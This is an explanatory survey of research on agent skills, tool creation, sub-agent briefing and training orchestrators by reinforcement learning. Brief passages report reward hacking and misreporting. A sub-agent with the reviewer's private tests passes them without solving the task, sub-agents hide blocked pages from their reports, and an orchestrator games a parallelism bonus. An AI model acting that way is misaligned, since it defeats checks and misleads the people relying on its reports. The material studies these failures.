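*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) collected 87 tasks with automatic checks, along with skills written by people who knew the subject. Averaged over 18 combinations of model and agent software, the human-written skills raised the success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. For three of the combinations, agents also wrote their own skills. One agent studied the task and wrote a skill without solving it, and then a fresh agent attempted the task with only that skill. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu et al., 2026) later made a similar comparison on 83 of the tasks with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna.

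| Model | Study | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Li and colleagues | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Li and colleagues | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Li and colleagues | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Tao and colleagues | 45.5% | 42.9% | 56.4% |

All four models did worse with their own skills than with none, though the size of the loss is less certain. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports an average loss of 1.3 points from an earlier version of *SkillsBench*, compared with 8 to 12 points in the later one. The benefit of human-written skills is probably overstated, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

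To find out what went wrong, Li and colleagues read a few runs chosen for their extreme results. In 10 of 12 runs with GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the agent never opened or mentioned the skill, so the skill's quality could not have affected the outcome. In one run with Claude, writing the skill used up the effort that should have gone into the task. The first agent had already produced a correct file but saved it in a temporary folder because it had been instructed not to solve the task.

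Another task required the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The self-written skill stated confidently that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script that converted them. Two agents ran the script without question, and their answers were out by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written skill contained the opposite warning, not to assume millimetres. (Ten days after these runs, the benchmark's checker began accepting the millimetre reading as well, so the wrong unit is less clear-cut than it first appeared.)

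In the clearest success for a self-written skill, Claude passed a task about stabilising a web page when it used its own skill and failed when it used the human-written one. The result was misleading because Claude's skill listed the page elements that the checker would inspect and the order in which to fix them, so it would have been little use on another page.

A skill written by a human can still be bad. In *SkillsBench*, human-written skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, sometimes by steering the agent towards an unnecessarily heavy method. The longest skills added only 0.7 points on average, while short and medium ones added about 20. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) describes a travel-planning skill that mainly explained how to run some scripts, which a capable agent could work out by reading the scripts. Agents also have to find the right skill. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills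 Work in the Wild* (2026), performance dropped substantially when agents had to choose which skills to load and irrelevant ones were mixed in.

Testing seems to matter more than who writes the skill. In the system that Tao and colleagues built, an agent runs a skill on tasks with automatic checks, looks for the cause of each failure and writes a revised version. A separate reviewer rejects versions that make no substantive change or that agents never load. GPT-6 Luna scored 60.7 percent with these skills, each revised at most four times, and 56.4 percent with human-written skills. Part of the gain came from letting the agent improve its own revision procedure first, since the score was 55.9 percent with the original procedure.

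This took an average of 8.7 million input tokens and 66,000 output tokens per skill, and it works only where a program can check the results. People also knew things the agent could not discover. On tasks that GPT-6 Luna had solved only with human-written skills, its success rate was 58.5 percent with those skills and 29.2 percent with the revised ones. Tao and colleagues chose these tasks because the human-written skills had worked on them, which exaggerates the gap.

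### Training one model to make and use tools

In LATM, a strong model made the tools and a cheaper one used them, and neither learned from the other's difficulties. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (August 2026) presents SMITH, which trains a single model to do both through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward.

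Half of the exercises are about building. The model receives four solved examples and writes a Python function with a matching definition. A recent copy of the model then tries 16 harder questions of the same type with the tool. In simplified notation, the main reward is:

reward = format + (correct answers through the tool / 16)

The format term is 0.5 if the function and its definition agree, and 0 otherwise. A tool that leads to 12 correct answers earns 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. An answer the copy reaches without a successful tool call earns nothing, so the model can't collect the reward by writing a useless tool and solving the questions without it. The questions are harder than the examples, which also penalises tools that only fit the examples. A language-model judge separately rewards the quality of the code and the definition.

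In the other half of the exercises, the model has to answer a question with a tool from a shared pool, and it sees only the tool's definition, not its code. An unclear definition written in one exercise can therefore cause a failure in another.

After training on 13 kinds of puzzle, such as converting numbers between bases, Qwen3-4B correctly answered 79.9 percent of questions on ten kinds it had not practised. Without the training, the same model scored 58.3 percent when it made tools by the LATM method, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 74.1 percent. The trained model used about 100 output tokens per question, compared with about 3,200 for step-by-step reasoning without tools.

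Another small model, trained to imitate a larger model's code-writing runs, scored higher than SMITH on the practised puzzles (92.2 to 85.2 percent) but only 63.2 percent on the new ones. This suggests that rewarding tools for working on unseen questions teaches more general skills than imitation does. But the puzzles have exact answers that a program can check, which many real tasks lack. Without such a check, training could reward a plausible but faulty tool.

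### When a tool pays for itself

Even a sound tool may not be worth making. Suppose it costs 40 cents to make and 2 cents to use, while solving the problem afresh costs 10 cents. Each use saves 8 cents, so the tool breaks even after 40/8 = 5 uses. In general:

break-even uses = M / (S − U)

Here M is the cost of making the tool, S the cost of solving the problem from scratch and U the cost of using the tool. For the 40 papers on plastics, making and using the tool would cost $1.20 in total, compared with $4.00 for solving the problem from scratch each time. At these prices, a tool that the agent used only once, like most of the saved programs in the *CUAWright* experiments, would cost more than it saved.

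At the fulfilment centre, generating all 44 tools took about 800,000 tokens. The tools cut the average alarm from 14,998 output tokens to 6,225, a saving of 8,773, so they break even after about 91 alarms (800,000 ÷ 8,773). They had already handled more than 5,000. This estimate is rough because a stronger model generated the tools, and its tokens may cost more. It also leaves out the time people spent specifying the correct answers and reviewing the tools.

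Keeping a tool can lower an agent's accuracy even when the agent doesn't use it. In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) enlarged a library from 30 to 240 tools while keeping the tasks the same. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell to 34.5 percent when it received the whole library, but stayed at or above 53.8 percent when it received a small selection of tools for each type of task.

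To choose that selection, their method removes one tool's output from the record of a finished task and measures how much less likely the model finds its own answer:

I(s) = L(y | h) − L(y | h without s)

Here y is the answer, h is the record, s is the tool and L is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Tools with high average scores stay in the selection. The score measures how much the model relied on a tool, and Zhang and colleagues do not check at this stage whether the answer was correct. A faulty tool could therefore stay in the selection if the model relies on it.

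A hidden bug adds another cost to every use. Let q be the extra chance of a wrong result compared with solving the problem afresh, and let W be the cost of a wrong result. The sum becomes:

break-even uses = M / (S − U − q × W)

If the bottom line is zero or negative, the tool never pays for itself. The table assumes that each wrong result costs $1, and it rounds the number of uses up to a whole number.

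| Tool | Cost to make | Average saving per use | Uses to break even | Net saving over 40 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | 40 cents | 8 cents | 5 | $2.80 |
| Wrong in 5% of uses | 40 cents | 3 cents | 14 | $0.80 |
| Wrong in 10% of uses | 40 cents | −2 cents | never | −$1.20 |
| Tested, wrong in 1% of uses | 80 cents | 7 cents | 12 | $2.00 |

If a tool makes fewer mistakes than fresh code, as in the fulfilment centre, q is negative and the tool pays for itself sooner.

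The average doesn't show how a tool's errors cluster. A tool repeats the same mistake whenever the same conditions arise, whereas code that an agent writes afresh may go wrong in different ways each time. If the researcher finds that the graph reader misreads logarithmic axes and knows which four papers have them, redoing those four costs 40 cents. If the researcher doesn't know which papers are affected, all 40 have to be redone for $4.00. Adding the $1.20 already spent on the tool brings the total to $5.20, more than the work would have cost without the tool.

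Good records reduce this burden. The Amazon system logs the version, inputs and outputs of every tool call, and a monitoring agent reviews the logs. The agent detected that a data source had started reporting 75 percent as 0.75 instead of 75, an error that no test before deployment could have found.

Testing a tool before keeping it also reduces the risk, but it raises the cost of making the tool. In the table, spending 40 cents on tests cuts the error rate from 5 to 1 percent and increases the saving over 40 papers from 80 cents to $2.00. For only five papers, the tool would lose 45 cents with the tests and 25 cents without them, so the agent would do better to read the graphs one at a time.

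## Starting and briefing other agents

When an orchestrator starts a sub-agent, it has to decide what the sub-agent should do, what information it should have, which tools it may use and which model it should run on. It sets these out in a message called the brief. The orchestrator also has to decide when to send the brief, because some subtasks depend on the results of others. Most sub-agents can't ask questions about the brief or see the conversation that led to it, so omissions are hard to fix once the work has started.

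A sub-agent also receives some text that the orchestrator did not write. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an ordinary sub-agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, receives the brief along with its own standing instructions, the project's instruction files, a snapshot of the code and any preloaded skills. Claude Code can also create a fork, a sub-agent that inherits the whole conversation and the original agent's instructions, tools and model. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) describes a similar function in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A fork needs little briefing, but it starts with a fuller context window and any mistakes already in the conversation. It is therefore a poor choice for checking work that the conversation produced.

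### From expert roles to working briefs

In 2023, the systems AgentVerse and AutoAgents used a language model to write a set of expert roles for each task, and the resulting team then followed a largely fixed procedure. *Adaptive In-Conversation Team Building for Language Model Agents* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Captain Agent, which rebuilds the team at each step. It lists the roles that the next subtask needs, searches a library for matching agents and writes a new agent where none fits. The team discusses the subtask in a group chat. A separate model then reports the conclusion and any contradictions, and Captain Agent either changes the team or its instructions, or finishes. On five kinds of task with GPT-4, Captain Agent averaged 84.3 percent, compared with 63.6 percent for a reimplementation of AutoAgents. However, an assistant paired with an agent that executed its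 code reached 79.9 percent without any invented experts.

Later systems have largely dropped the role-play. In AOrchestra, from February 2026, the sub-agent's prompt for general questions contains a task, some context, a list of tools and the number of steps remaining, but it doesn't assign a character. The prompt for programming still opens by calling the model an autonomous software engineering agent, but this line is fixed and not written by the orchestrator. Where systems still use roles such as "coder" and "reviewer", the roles mainly determine what information each agent receives and what it may change.

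### How AOrchestra delegates

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, describe any agent by four parts:

Φ = (I, C, T, M)

I is the instruction, including what counts as success. C is the context, meaning the background and earlier findings that the agent needs. T is the set of tools and M is the model. The orchestrator is an agent of this kind too, but it has only two tools, Delegate(Φ) and Finish(y), where y is the final answer. It can't search the web or run code itself. On general questions, it works like this:

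1. The orchestrator reads the task, the record of earlier attempts, the number of attempts left and a price list of models.
2. If the record already answers the task, it finishes.
3. Otherwise, it writes a brief for the remaining work and delegates.
4. The sub-agent works for up to 50 steps with the tools in its brief, then returns its result.
5. A reviewer model reads the log of the sub-agent's actions and summarises what it completed and what remains. The orchestrator then starts again from the first step, for at most ten attempts.

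The aim is to maximise the expected value of:

success − λ × cost

Success is 1 or 0, and λ is the amount subtracted for each dollar spent. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and file handling, AOrchestra answered 80.0 percent correctly at an average cost of 79 cents with sub-agents running on Gemini 3 Flash. With sub-agents on DeepSeek V3.2, it answered 67.9 percent correctly at 14 cents. The more expensive model adds about 12 percentage points for an extra 65 cents, so it is worth using if a correct answer is worth more than about $5.40 (0.65 ÷ 0.121), or equivalently if λ is below about 0.19.

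The orchestrator can also choose a different model for each brief, but it did not do this very well at first. With a mixed pool of models it scored 72.1 percent at 70 cents, well below the result from always using Gemini and only slightly cheaper. After another model had revised the orchestrator's instructions in the light of earlier runs, it scored 75.2 percent at 57 cents. (Ruan and colleagues also trained a small model to act as orchestrator.)

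One GAIA question shows how context builds up from brief to brief. The task was to count the figures with a visible hand in a set of the twelve Chinese zodiac animals, part of a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The orchestrator's first brief suggested catalogue numbers from the model's memory. They belonged to unrelated drawings, so the second brief warned against using them. The fifth sub-agent ran out of time, but it had found that the snake's sleeves cover its hands, and the orchestrator included this in the sixth brief. The orchestrator then sent three more sub-agents to check the other animals before giving the correct answer, 11. The run cost $3.06, nearly four times the average.

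### What AOrchestra's results show

Ruan and colleagues compared AOrchestra with four existing agent systems. They used 70 of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 100 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Each cell gives AOrchestra's success rate on the first attempt, followed by the best competitor's.

| Sub-agent model | GAIA | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
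| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% v 66.1% (OpenHands) | 52.9% v 34.3% (Mini-SWE) | 82% v 64% (ReAct) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 67.9% v 63.6% (OpenHands) | 31.4% v 30.0% (Mini-SWE) | 76% v 84% (Mini-SWE) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.6% v 54.5% (OpenHands) | 35.7% v 34.3% (Claude Code) | 70% v 68% (OpenHands) |

The large gains are all in the first row. In the other two rows, the orchestrator still ran on Gemini 3 Flash, so some of the small advantage may come from mixing in a second model. All the systems had the same 500-step limit, but their costs differed. On GAIA with Gemini, ReAct (a simple single agent) cost 7 cents per question, while AOrchestra cost 79 cents.

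A later test by Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, found much smaller gains. With Gemini 3 Flash, AOrchestra led the better of two single agents, ReAct and Mini-SWE, by about one point on both GAIA (76.4 to 75.2 percent) and SWE-bench Verified (76 to 75 percent). On GAIA2, where circumstances can change while the agent works, it scored 39.8 percent, below ReAct's 46.9 percent. Feng and colleagues were promoting a rival system, but the two papers' results differ mainly in the single agents' scores. ReAct scored 49.1 percent on GAIA in the first paper and 69.1 percent in the second with the same model, so much of AOrchestra's original lead came from the weakness of the agents it was compared with.

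### A complete brief for the chemistry subtask

In the plastics example, the orchestrator needs a specialist model to work out which of the 40 papers report comparable measurements. A four-part brief for this subtask might read as follows.

- Instruction: Sort the 40 papers in the "papers" folder into groups whose degradation rates a reader can compare directly. Read the abstract, methods section and captions of each. Record what the researchers measured, the unit, the temperature, the surroundings (such as soil or seawater), the sample's thickness, and anything else that you think affects the comparison. Save one row per paper in "conditions.csv", with page numbers. Write "not stated" where a paper omits something. Do not read values from the graphs. Finish when every paper has a row, and list any paper that you could not read, with the reason.
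- Context: The user wants to compare how fast one plastic degrades. Another agent is building a tool to read the graphs, and your groups will decide which of its numbers go in the same table. At least two papers measure lost mass and one measures carbon dioxide given off. I suspect that these are not interchangeable, but I have not checked. The text extractor returned nothing for papers 7 and 22, so open their pages as images. Some of the papers are unpublished and must stay in the sandbox.
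- Tools: the text extractor, the page viewer and the Python sandbox.
- Model: the available model with the best results on chemistry questions, even though it costs more than the orchestrator's own.

The sub-agent's knowledge of chemistry comes from the model chosen for it. Telling the orchestrator's own model to act as a polymer chemist would not give it knowledge it lacks. The orchestrator may be unable to identify which conditions matter, so the brief includes a request for "anything else" that affects the comparison. In the context, the orchestrator marks its suspicion about the two measurements as unchecked so that the sub-agent doesn't treat it as established fact.

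The sub-agent's tools don't include the image cropper or the ability to start more sub-agents, because the subtask needs neither. AOrchestra's format requires only an instruction and a model, so an orchestrator could omit the context without triggering an error.

### Missing and invented context

Ruan and colleagues tested sub-agents on 50 GAIA questions, giving them none of the orchestrator's context, all of it, or a selection. They report average scores of 86, 84 and 96 percent respectively, but their scores by difficulty level work out to 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, or 84, 84 and 92 percent. Selected context did best on either count, though its lead on the second is only four questions.

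Models often make this selection badly. In *PerspectiveGap*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 33 models the roles in a team and between 7 and 13 pieces of information, and scored whether the models gave each role exactly what it needed. The average pass rate was 17.2 percent. GPT-5.5 did best with 62.0 percent, and Claude Fable 5 reached 31.4 percent. One common error was leaving out background that several roles shared, which models failed to assign to reviewers in 17 to 45 percent of cases, depending on the team's structure. One missing or extra item for any role counts as a failure, so the briefs may be better in use than the pass rates suggest. Sun and colleagues did not run the sub-agents to see whether the errors affected their work.

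A poor brief is only one possible reason that a sub-agent's work lacks something. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) distinguishes three, using the example of the exact field names that a program must read and write. The orchestrator may have known a name but left it out of every brief, it may never have learned the name, or the coding sub-agent may have received the name and still made a mistake. A better brief would fix only the first problem. In office workflows, *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes an agent that delegated work about an article without including the article's text. Other agents in that paper delegated in the wrong order or never delegated.

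An orchestrator can also add false details. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) had four models from 2025 look up simple facts, such as the release years of books. One title was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 told its sub-agent to find the year of the Lord Huron song of that name. The sub-agent returned 2015, the correct year for the song.

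The questions listed titles without saying they were books, so the orchestrator had to guess. GPT-5 usually guessed right with books from before its training data ended. With newer ones, only 4 to 6 percent of the details it added about the type of work were correct. The brief presented the guess as part of the task, so the sub-agent could not tell it from what the user had asked. AOrchestra partly guards against this on GAIA and Terminal-Bench, where its sub-agents see the user's original question next to the brief and could notice that the word "song" was an addition. Ruan and colleagues do not measure how much this helps.

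### Too much context

In tests by Sun and colleagues, models gave roles an average of 2.2 pieces of information per scenario that those roles should not have had, while GPT-5.5 gave 0.5. Some of this information was useless to the sub-agent, such as tips on writing prompts, which could help only the orchestrator. Other information could do damage. For example, a coding sub-agent that receives the private tests meant for the reviewer can write code that passes them without solving the problem, which is a form of reward hacking.

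Outdated notes can also mislead sub-agents. In *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026), a parent agent used incomplete records to work out which category of transactions was the largest, then corrected its conclusion when the rest arrived. Some sub-agents inherited the outdated note. A model with 1.7 billion parameters did worse after inheriting even one full copy with running totals, while stronger models withstood it. A brief note without the totals had no net effect on any model, so the figures may have contributed to the problem by making the note seem authoritative.

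Short reports also save money. *RobotUse* (2026) describes a robot-control system in which sub-agents work on individual goals and send back a written summary. A single agent doing the same work in one continuous conversation used 4.9 times as many tokens and cost 2.4 times as much. It succeeded in 40.8 percent of 120 attempts, compared with 45.0 percent for the system with sub-agents. The difference is only five attempts, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for the gain in success.

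### The wrong tools

An orchestrator usually chooses a sub-agent's tools before anyone has tried the subtask. Feng and colleagues describe a sub-agent given a GAIA question about Greenland's population in 2020, according to Wikipedia as of 1 January 2021. Its search tool and web-page reader returned only more recent figures, and it still had no answer after 26 actions.

In AOrchestra, the orchestrator could not have changed the sub-agent's tools until the sub-agent gave up or ran out of steps. POrchestra, built by Feng and colleagues, lets a sub-agent pause and ask for changes to its brief. Here the sub-agent asked for access to old versions of the page, and the orchestrator added a tool for running code and an example of how to query Wikipedia's page history. The sub-agent found the figure 56,081 with its next action and rounded it to the correct answer, 56,000. It kept everything it had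 already learned, whereas a replacement would have needed a new brief.

Feng and colleagues tested the value of such changes by disabling them one at a time on GAIA2. Success fell by 10.2 points when the orchestrator could not revise the task, 7.8 for the context, 7.1 for the tools and 6.3 for the number of steps. These tasks were chosen for their changing circumstances, so a good initial brief may matter more in stable ones. Despite the pauses, POrchestra with DeepSeek V3.2 sub-agents cost about 40 percent less per GAIA2 task than AOrchestra, mainly because its sub-agents wasted less work.

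### Reports that hide a failure

A sub-agent may hit an obstacle and leave it out of its report. Stojanovska and colleagues found this when websites refused access to a page. A single agent, which saw the refusal and could try another source, answered 73 percent of the affected questions correctly. With delegation, the orchestrator saw only the sub-agent's final answer, and accuracy was 52 to 54 percent. In one case, the orchestrator kept sending sub-agents to the World Bank's website, where each was blocked the same way.

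Telling sub-agents to report every page they cannot open raised GPT-5's accuracy on questions about economic growth by eight or nine points, but this was still far below the 89 percent it reached as a single agent. The same instruction lowered the accuracy of another model, gpt-oss-120b, by about the same amount. On questions about recent facts, orchestrators also immediately delegated the same question again after 8.8 percent of the correct answers they received.

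Supporting evidence seems to help the orchestrator judge a report. In POrchestra, a sub-agent's message contains its status, its request and the tool results that support them. Removing the tool results lowered success more than removing either of the other parts. AOrchestra's reviewer reads the log itself instead of relying on the sub-agent's account. In the plastics example, it could notice that the sub-agent had filled in the row for paper 22 without opening the paper.

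### A shared task graph

In the systems above, only the orchestrator has the overall plan, and each sub-agent is given only its own part. Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, tried a more open arrangement called LATTE. Its agents share a graph in which each node is a subtask and each arrow shows that one subtask must wait for another. The graph also records which agent is working on what.

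A lead agent draws up the initial subtasks. Worker agents can then claim any subtask that is ready, mark their own as complete and propose new ones they discover. Only the lead can assign work, take it back from a stalled worker, close a subtask early or order a check of the result. The number of active workers at any time is the smaller of the number available and the number of subtasks ready to start.

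For the plastics papers, "sort the papers" and "build a graph reader" could start at once, while "compare the rates" would wait for both. If the worker building the reader found logarithmic axes, it could add a subtask for the four papers that have them. As Mieczkowski and colleagues define this operation, however, a new subtask can wait for existing ones, but existing ones can't be changed to wait for it. The comparison might therefore start without those four papers.

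The researchers tested LATTE on data analysis, debugging, and extending a software library, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They compared it with a leader directing four workers, a team of equals, a version of LATTE whose graph could not change, and MetaGPT, a pipeline with fixed roles such as architect and engineer. Every team had five agents. The token and time figures cover only successful runs.

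| Team | Accuracy | Tokens per run | Minutes per run | Times agents overwrote each other's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 80% | 148,000 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Leader and workers | 70% | 379,000 | 5.9 | 22.8 |
| Team of equals | 74% | 419,000 | 3.7 | 35.4 |
| Fixed graph | 58% | 297,000 | 6.0 | – |
| MetaGPT | 34% | 397,000 | 11.5 | – |

LATTE's clearest advantage is that it used about 60 percent fewer tokens than the leader and workers. Its lead in accuracy over the team of equals could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Most of its lead in accuracy over the leader and workers came from extending the library, where it scored 40 percent and they scored 23 percent. The fixed graph also scored 40 percent there, which suggests that writing down the dependencies helped, but that changing them later added little when the agents knew all the required functions in advance. In debugging, however, LATTE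 scored 100 percent and the fixed graph scored 44 percent, presumably because nobody could list the necessary repairs before the work began.

The experiments compare ways of organising a team but do not test a single agent working alone. The tasks also divide naturally into parts, and Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that drawing a graph may not be worthwhile for short or simple tasks.

Workers that share a graph still need good briefs. To keep the context small, LATTE shows each worker only its own subtask and the ones directly before it. If the lead drew an arrow from the graph reader to the comparison but forgot the one from the sorted papers, the worker making the comparison would receive the numbers without the groups that show which of them are comparable.

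## Training a model to delegate

In most of the systems described so far, developers write instructions that tell the orchestrator how to delegate. These instructions are easy to change, but developers have to make decisions about tasks they have not seen. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, describes Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which a lead agent directs several others. Anthropic's prompts defined roles such as a search agent and a citations agent, and specified how many agents to start. Epoch AI expected training to replace such rules and to correct faults such as starting 50 agents for a simple task.

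A rule to use three agents might suit a comparison of 12 papers but not a comparison of two or 40. With reinforcement learning, an orchestrator can instead learn from its own attempts to divide up many different tasks.

In experiments by Feng and colleagues, training improved a small orchestrator, Qwen3.5-9B, in all three systems they tried. In AOrchestra, for example, its success rate on GAIA2 rose from 29.7 percent with prompting alone to 39.1 percent after it learned to imitate expert runs. Further training that rewarded success raised it to 40.0 percent. Most of this gain came from imitation, but imitation requires expert runs, and an orchestrator that only imitates is unlikely to find a better division of labour than its examples contain.

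### Five decisions to learn

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys 84 works and proposes a common way to describe what a team of agents does. An orchestration trace is a graph of events over time, such as starting an agent, sending it a message, receiving its result and stopping. Zhang divides the orchestrator's job into five decisions, which in the plastics example would be:

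- when to start an agent: whether 40 papers are worth splitting up at all
- whom to delegate to: the chemistry model or a cheaper general one
- how to communicate: what to put in each brief and what the reports should contain
- how to combine the results: what to do if two agents disagree about a paper
- when to stop: whether to accept the table or pay for another check

In the works collected up to 4 May 2026, Zhang found no reinforcement-learning method that explicitly trained an orchestrator to decide when to stop. Orchestrators do learn something about stopping indirectly, because the final score depends on when they stopped. This matters in practice because untrained orchestrators sometimes delegate a question again after receiving the correct answer. Zhang selected and labelled the works alone, so the survey is a guide to where research is thin, not a complete count.

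### Sharing one score among many decisions

The credit problem is working out which decisions deserve the reward or the blame for a team's result. If an orchestrator starts ten workers, each with an independent 95 percent chance of doing its part correctly, and the final table is right only if all ten succeed, about 40 percent of runs will fail (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In the average failed run, almost nine of the ten workers did nothing wrong, yet the only score is a zero for the whole team. In other tasks, where some mistakes don't affect the result, a correct final answer can also hide a worker's mistake.

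GRPO, a widely used training method, shows the difficulty. The model attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of four attempts earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successful attempts get an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. The basic method applies that advantage to everything the model wrote in the attempt, so a sensible brief in a failed run becomes less likely, along with the mistake that caused the failure. Over many attempts, these errors average out and good decisions become more likely, but each attempt may involve dozens of agents, so running enough of them takes a lot of computation.

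Finer-grained training signals are rare. In Zhang's collection, 23 works assign reward or credit to individual agents, eight to the orchestrator and two to single messages. Only one work estimates how the result would have changed if an agent had sent a different message.

A common answer is to train the orchestrator and freeze the workers' models, leaving them unchanged. Training then treats the workers' reports as part of the environment, like the output of a search tool, and adjusts only the orchestrator's decisions. This also makes training more stable, because the orchestrator doesn't have to adapt to workers that are changing at the same time. But the orchestrator's decisions still all share one score, and the workers never learn to write more useful reports.

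Two projects from November 2026 train the workers too. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) presents LEAD-RL, which updates the main agent and its sub-agents together and divides the credit according to how much each sub-agent's report contributed. *s³* (2026) trains whole teams to cooperate, but only in teams of four. Its models have 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the models in commercial products.

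### Moonshot's Agent Swarm

The best-documented commercial example comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. *Kimi K2.5*, its February 2026 technical report, describes an orchestrator that can create sub-agents and run them in parallel. The sub-agents run on fixed, earlier versions of the model. To save computing power, Moonshot first trained the orchestrator with small sub-agents and later switched to larger ones.

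The reward has three terms:

reward = λ₁ × parallel + λ₂ × finished + performance

The performance term measures the quality of the final result. The parallel term rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, and the finished term rewards it for subtasks they complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the performance term remains.

The parallel term guards against what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator falls back to doing everything itself. Suppose that early in training it succeeds in 50 percent of tasks alone and in 40 percent with helpers, because it still writes poor briefs. Rewarded for results alone, it would delegate less and less, and would never get the practice it needs to delegate well. A temporary bonus of 0.2 for using helpers would make delegating worth 0.6 on average and working alone 0.5. (These figures are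 invented.)

An orchestrator could collect that bonus by starting many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly, a form of reward hacking that Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The reward term for finished subtasks weakens this incentive, since pointless or impossible subtasks tend to remain incomplete. The orchestrator could presumably still earn both bonuses with trivial subtasks, which is another reason to phase the bonuses out.

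The training tasks also encourage delegation. Moonshot wrote prompts that call for searching many independent sources, following several lines of reasoning, analysing long documents or downloading many files. The prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel, but a single agent would struggle to finish within the limits on steps and tool calls.

### Counting the longest path

Moonshot limits a run by its critical steps, a measure of how long the work takes when sub-agents run side by side. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool or starts a group of sub-agents. The count is:

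critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

Suppose three workers run in parallel and take 10, 14 and 8 steps. The stage ends when the slowest finishes, so their work counts as 14 steps. The formula also adds the orchestrator's own steps, usually one, for a total of 15. Doing the same work one step at a time would take 33 steps, the workers' 32 plus the orchestrator's one.

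This rewards dividing the work evenly, because adding workers shortens the stage only if it shortens the longest job. If the orchestrator split the 8-step job between two workers, the stage would still take 15 steps, because the 14-step job would still be the longest. If it instead split the 14-step job into two jobs of seven steps, the 10-step job would become the longest and the stage would take 11 steps.

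Critical steps measure how long a task takes, but the user pays for all 32 steps, plus the orchestrator's own, however it arranges them. The measure also counts every step as equally long, although reading a 600-page document takes longer than opening a web page.

### What the swarm gained

In Moonshot's tests, the swarm scored higher than the same model working alone. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent web research, the swarm scored 78.4 percent, up from 60.6 percent for the single model. On WideSearch, which asks for large tables of facts, the score rose from 72.7 to 79.0 percent, and the swarm reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times as fast. On an internal benchmark of large search, download, reading and writing tasks, the score rose from 41.6 to 58.3 percent.

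The gain on BrowseComp looks smaller against a better single agent. When Moonshot let the single agent discard old tool results as its context window filled, the agent scored 74.9 percent, 3.5 points below the swarm. Much of the swarm's advantage there may have come from keeping each context window short.

The comparison also combines two changes, since the swarm had both sub-agents and an orchestrator trained to use them. Moonshot does not report how an untrained orchestrator would have done with the same sub-agents, though accuracy and parallelism both rose during training. All three benchmarks suit parallel work, so they provide little evidence about whether the model learned not to split small tasks.

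An outside test suggests that Kimi K2.5 learned to run many sub-agents at once better than it learned to use them well. *SwarmBench* (2026) measured how many sub-agents each orchestrator kept running at once and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Sub-agents that wait for one another or repeat each other's work increase the number running at once without saving time.

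### What later Kimi models changed

The changes to the swarm that Kimi describes publicly are mostly in scale. According to Zhang, K2.5 could coordinate up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps, and K2.6 raised these limits to 300 and 4,000. At these limits, each sub-agent would average 15 steps in K2.5 and about 13 in K2.6, so the number of sub-agents grew while the work per sub-agent stayed about the same. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* adds that the main agent handles 15 steps. Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, a help page for the newer K3 Swarm model, lists the same limits as K2.6 and names the same training method.

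The July announcement of K3 by Kimi (2026) gives no new details about how the company trains the swarm. It mentions one project in which more than 20 sub-agents worked in parallel to analyze 391 gravitational-wave events. It also reports that K3 scored 90.4 percent on BrowseComp with a million-token context window and no trimming of the context, and it doesn't mention a swarm for this result. That score is 12 points above that of K2.5's swarm. K3 is a much stronger model overall, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the longer window, but it shows that a benefit of delegation measured on one model may not carry over to the next.

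### Choosing workers from a fixed pool

Kimi's orchestrator creates its own sub-agents, whereas two academic systems from 2025 learn to choose among existing models. These two systems differ in how much they decide in advance.

*Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Puppeteer, in which an orchestrator picks one agent at a time, based on the progress so far. Each agent combines a language model with a way of reasoning, such as planning or criticising, and possibly a tool. One of the orchestrator's choices ends the task, so it learns to stop, but only as part of learning which agent to pick.

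Its reward is the quality of the final answer minus a charge for computing. The charge for step t is proportional to:

computing used × log(1 + t / maximum steps)

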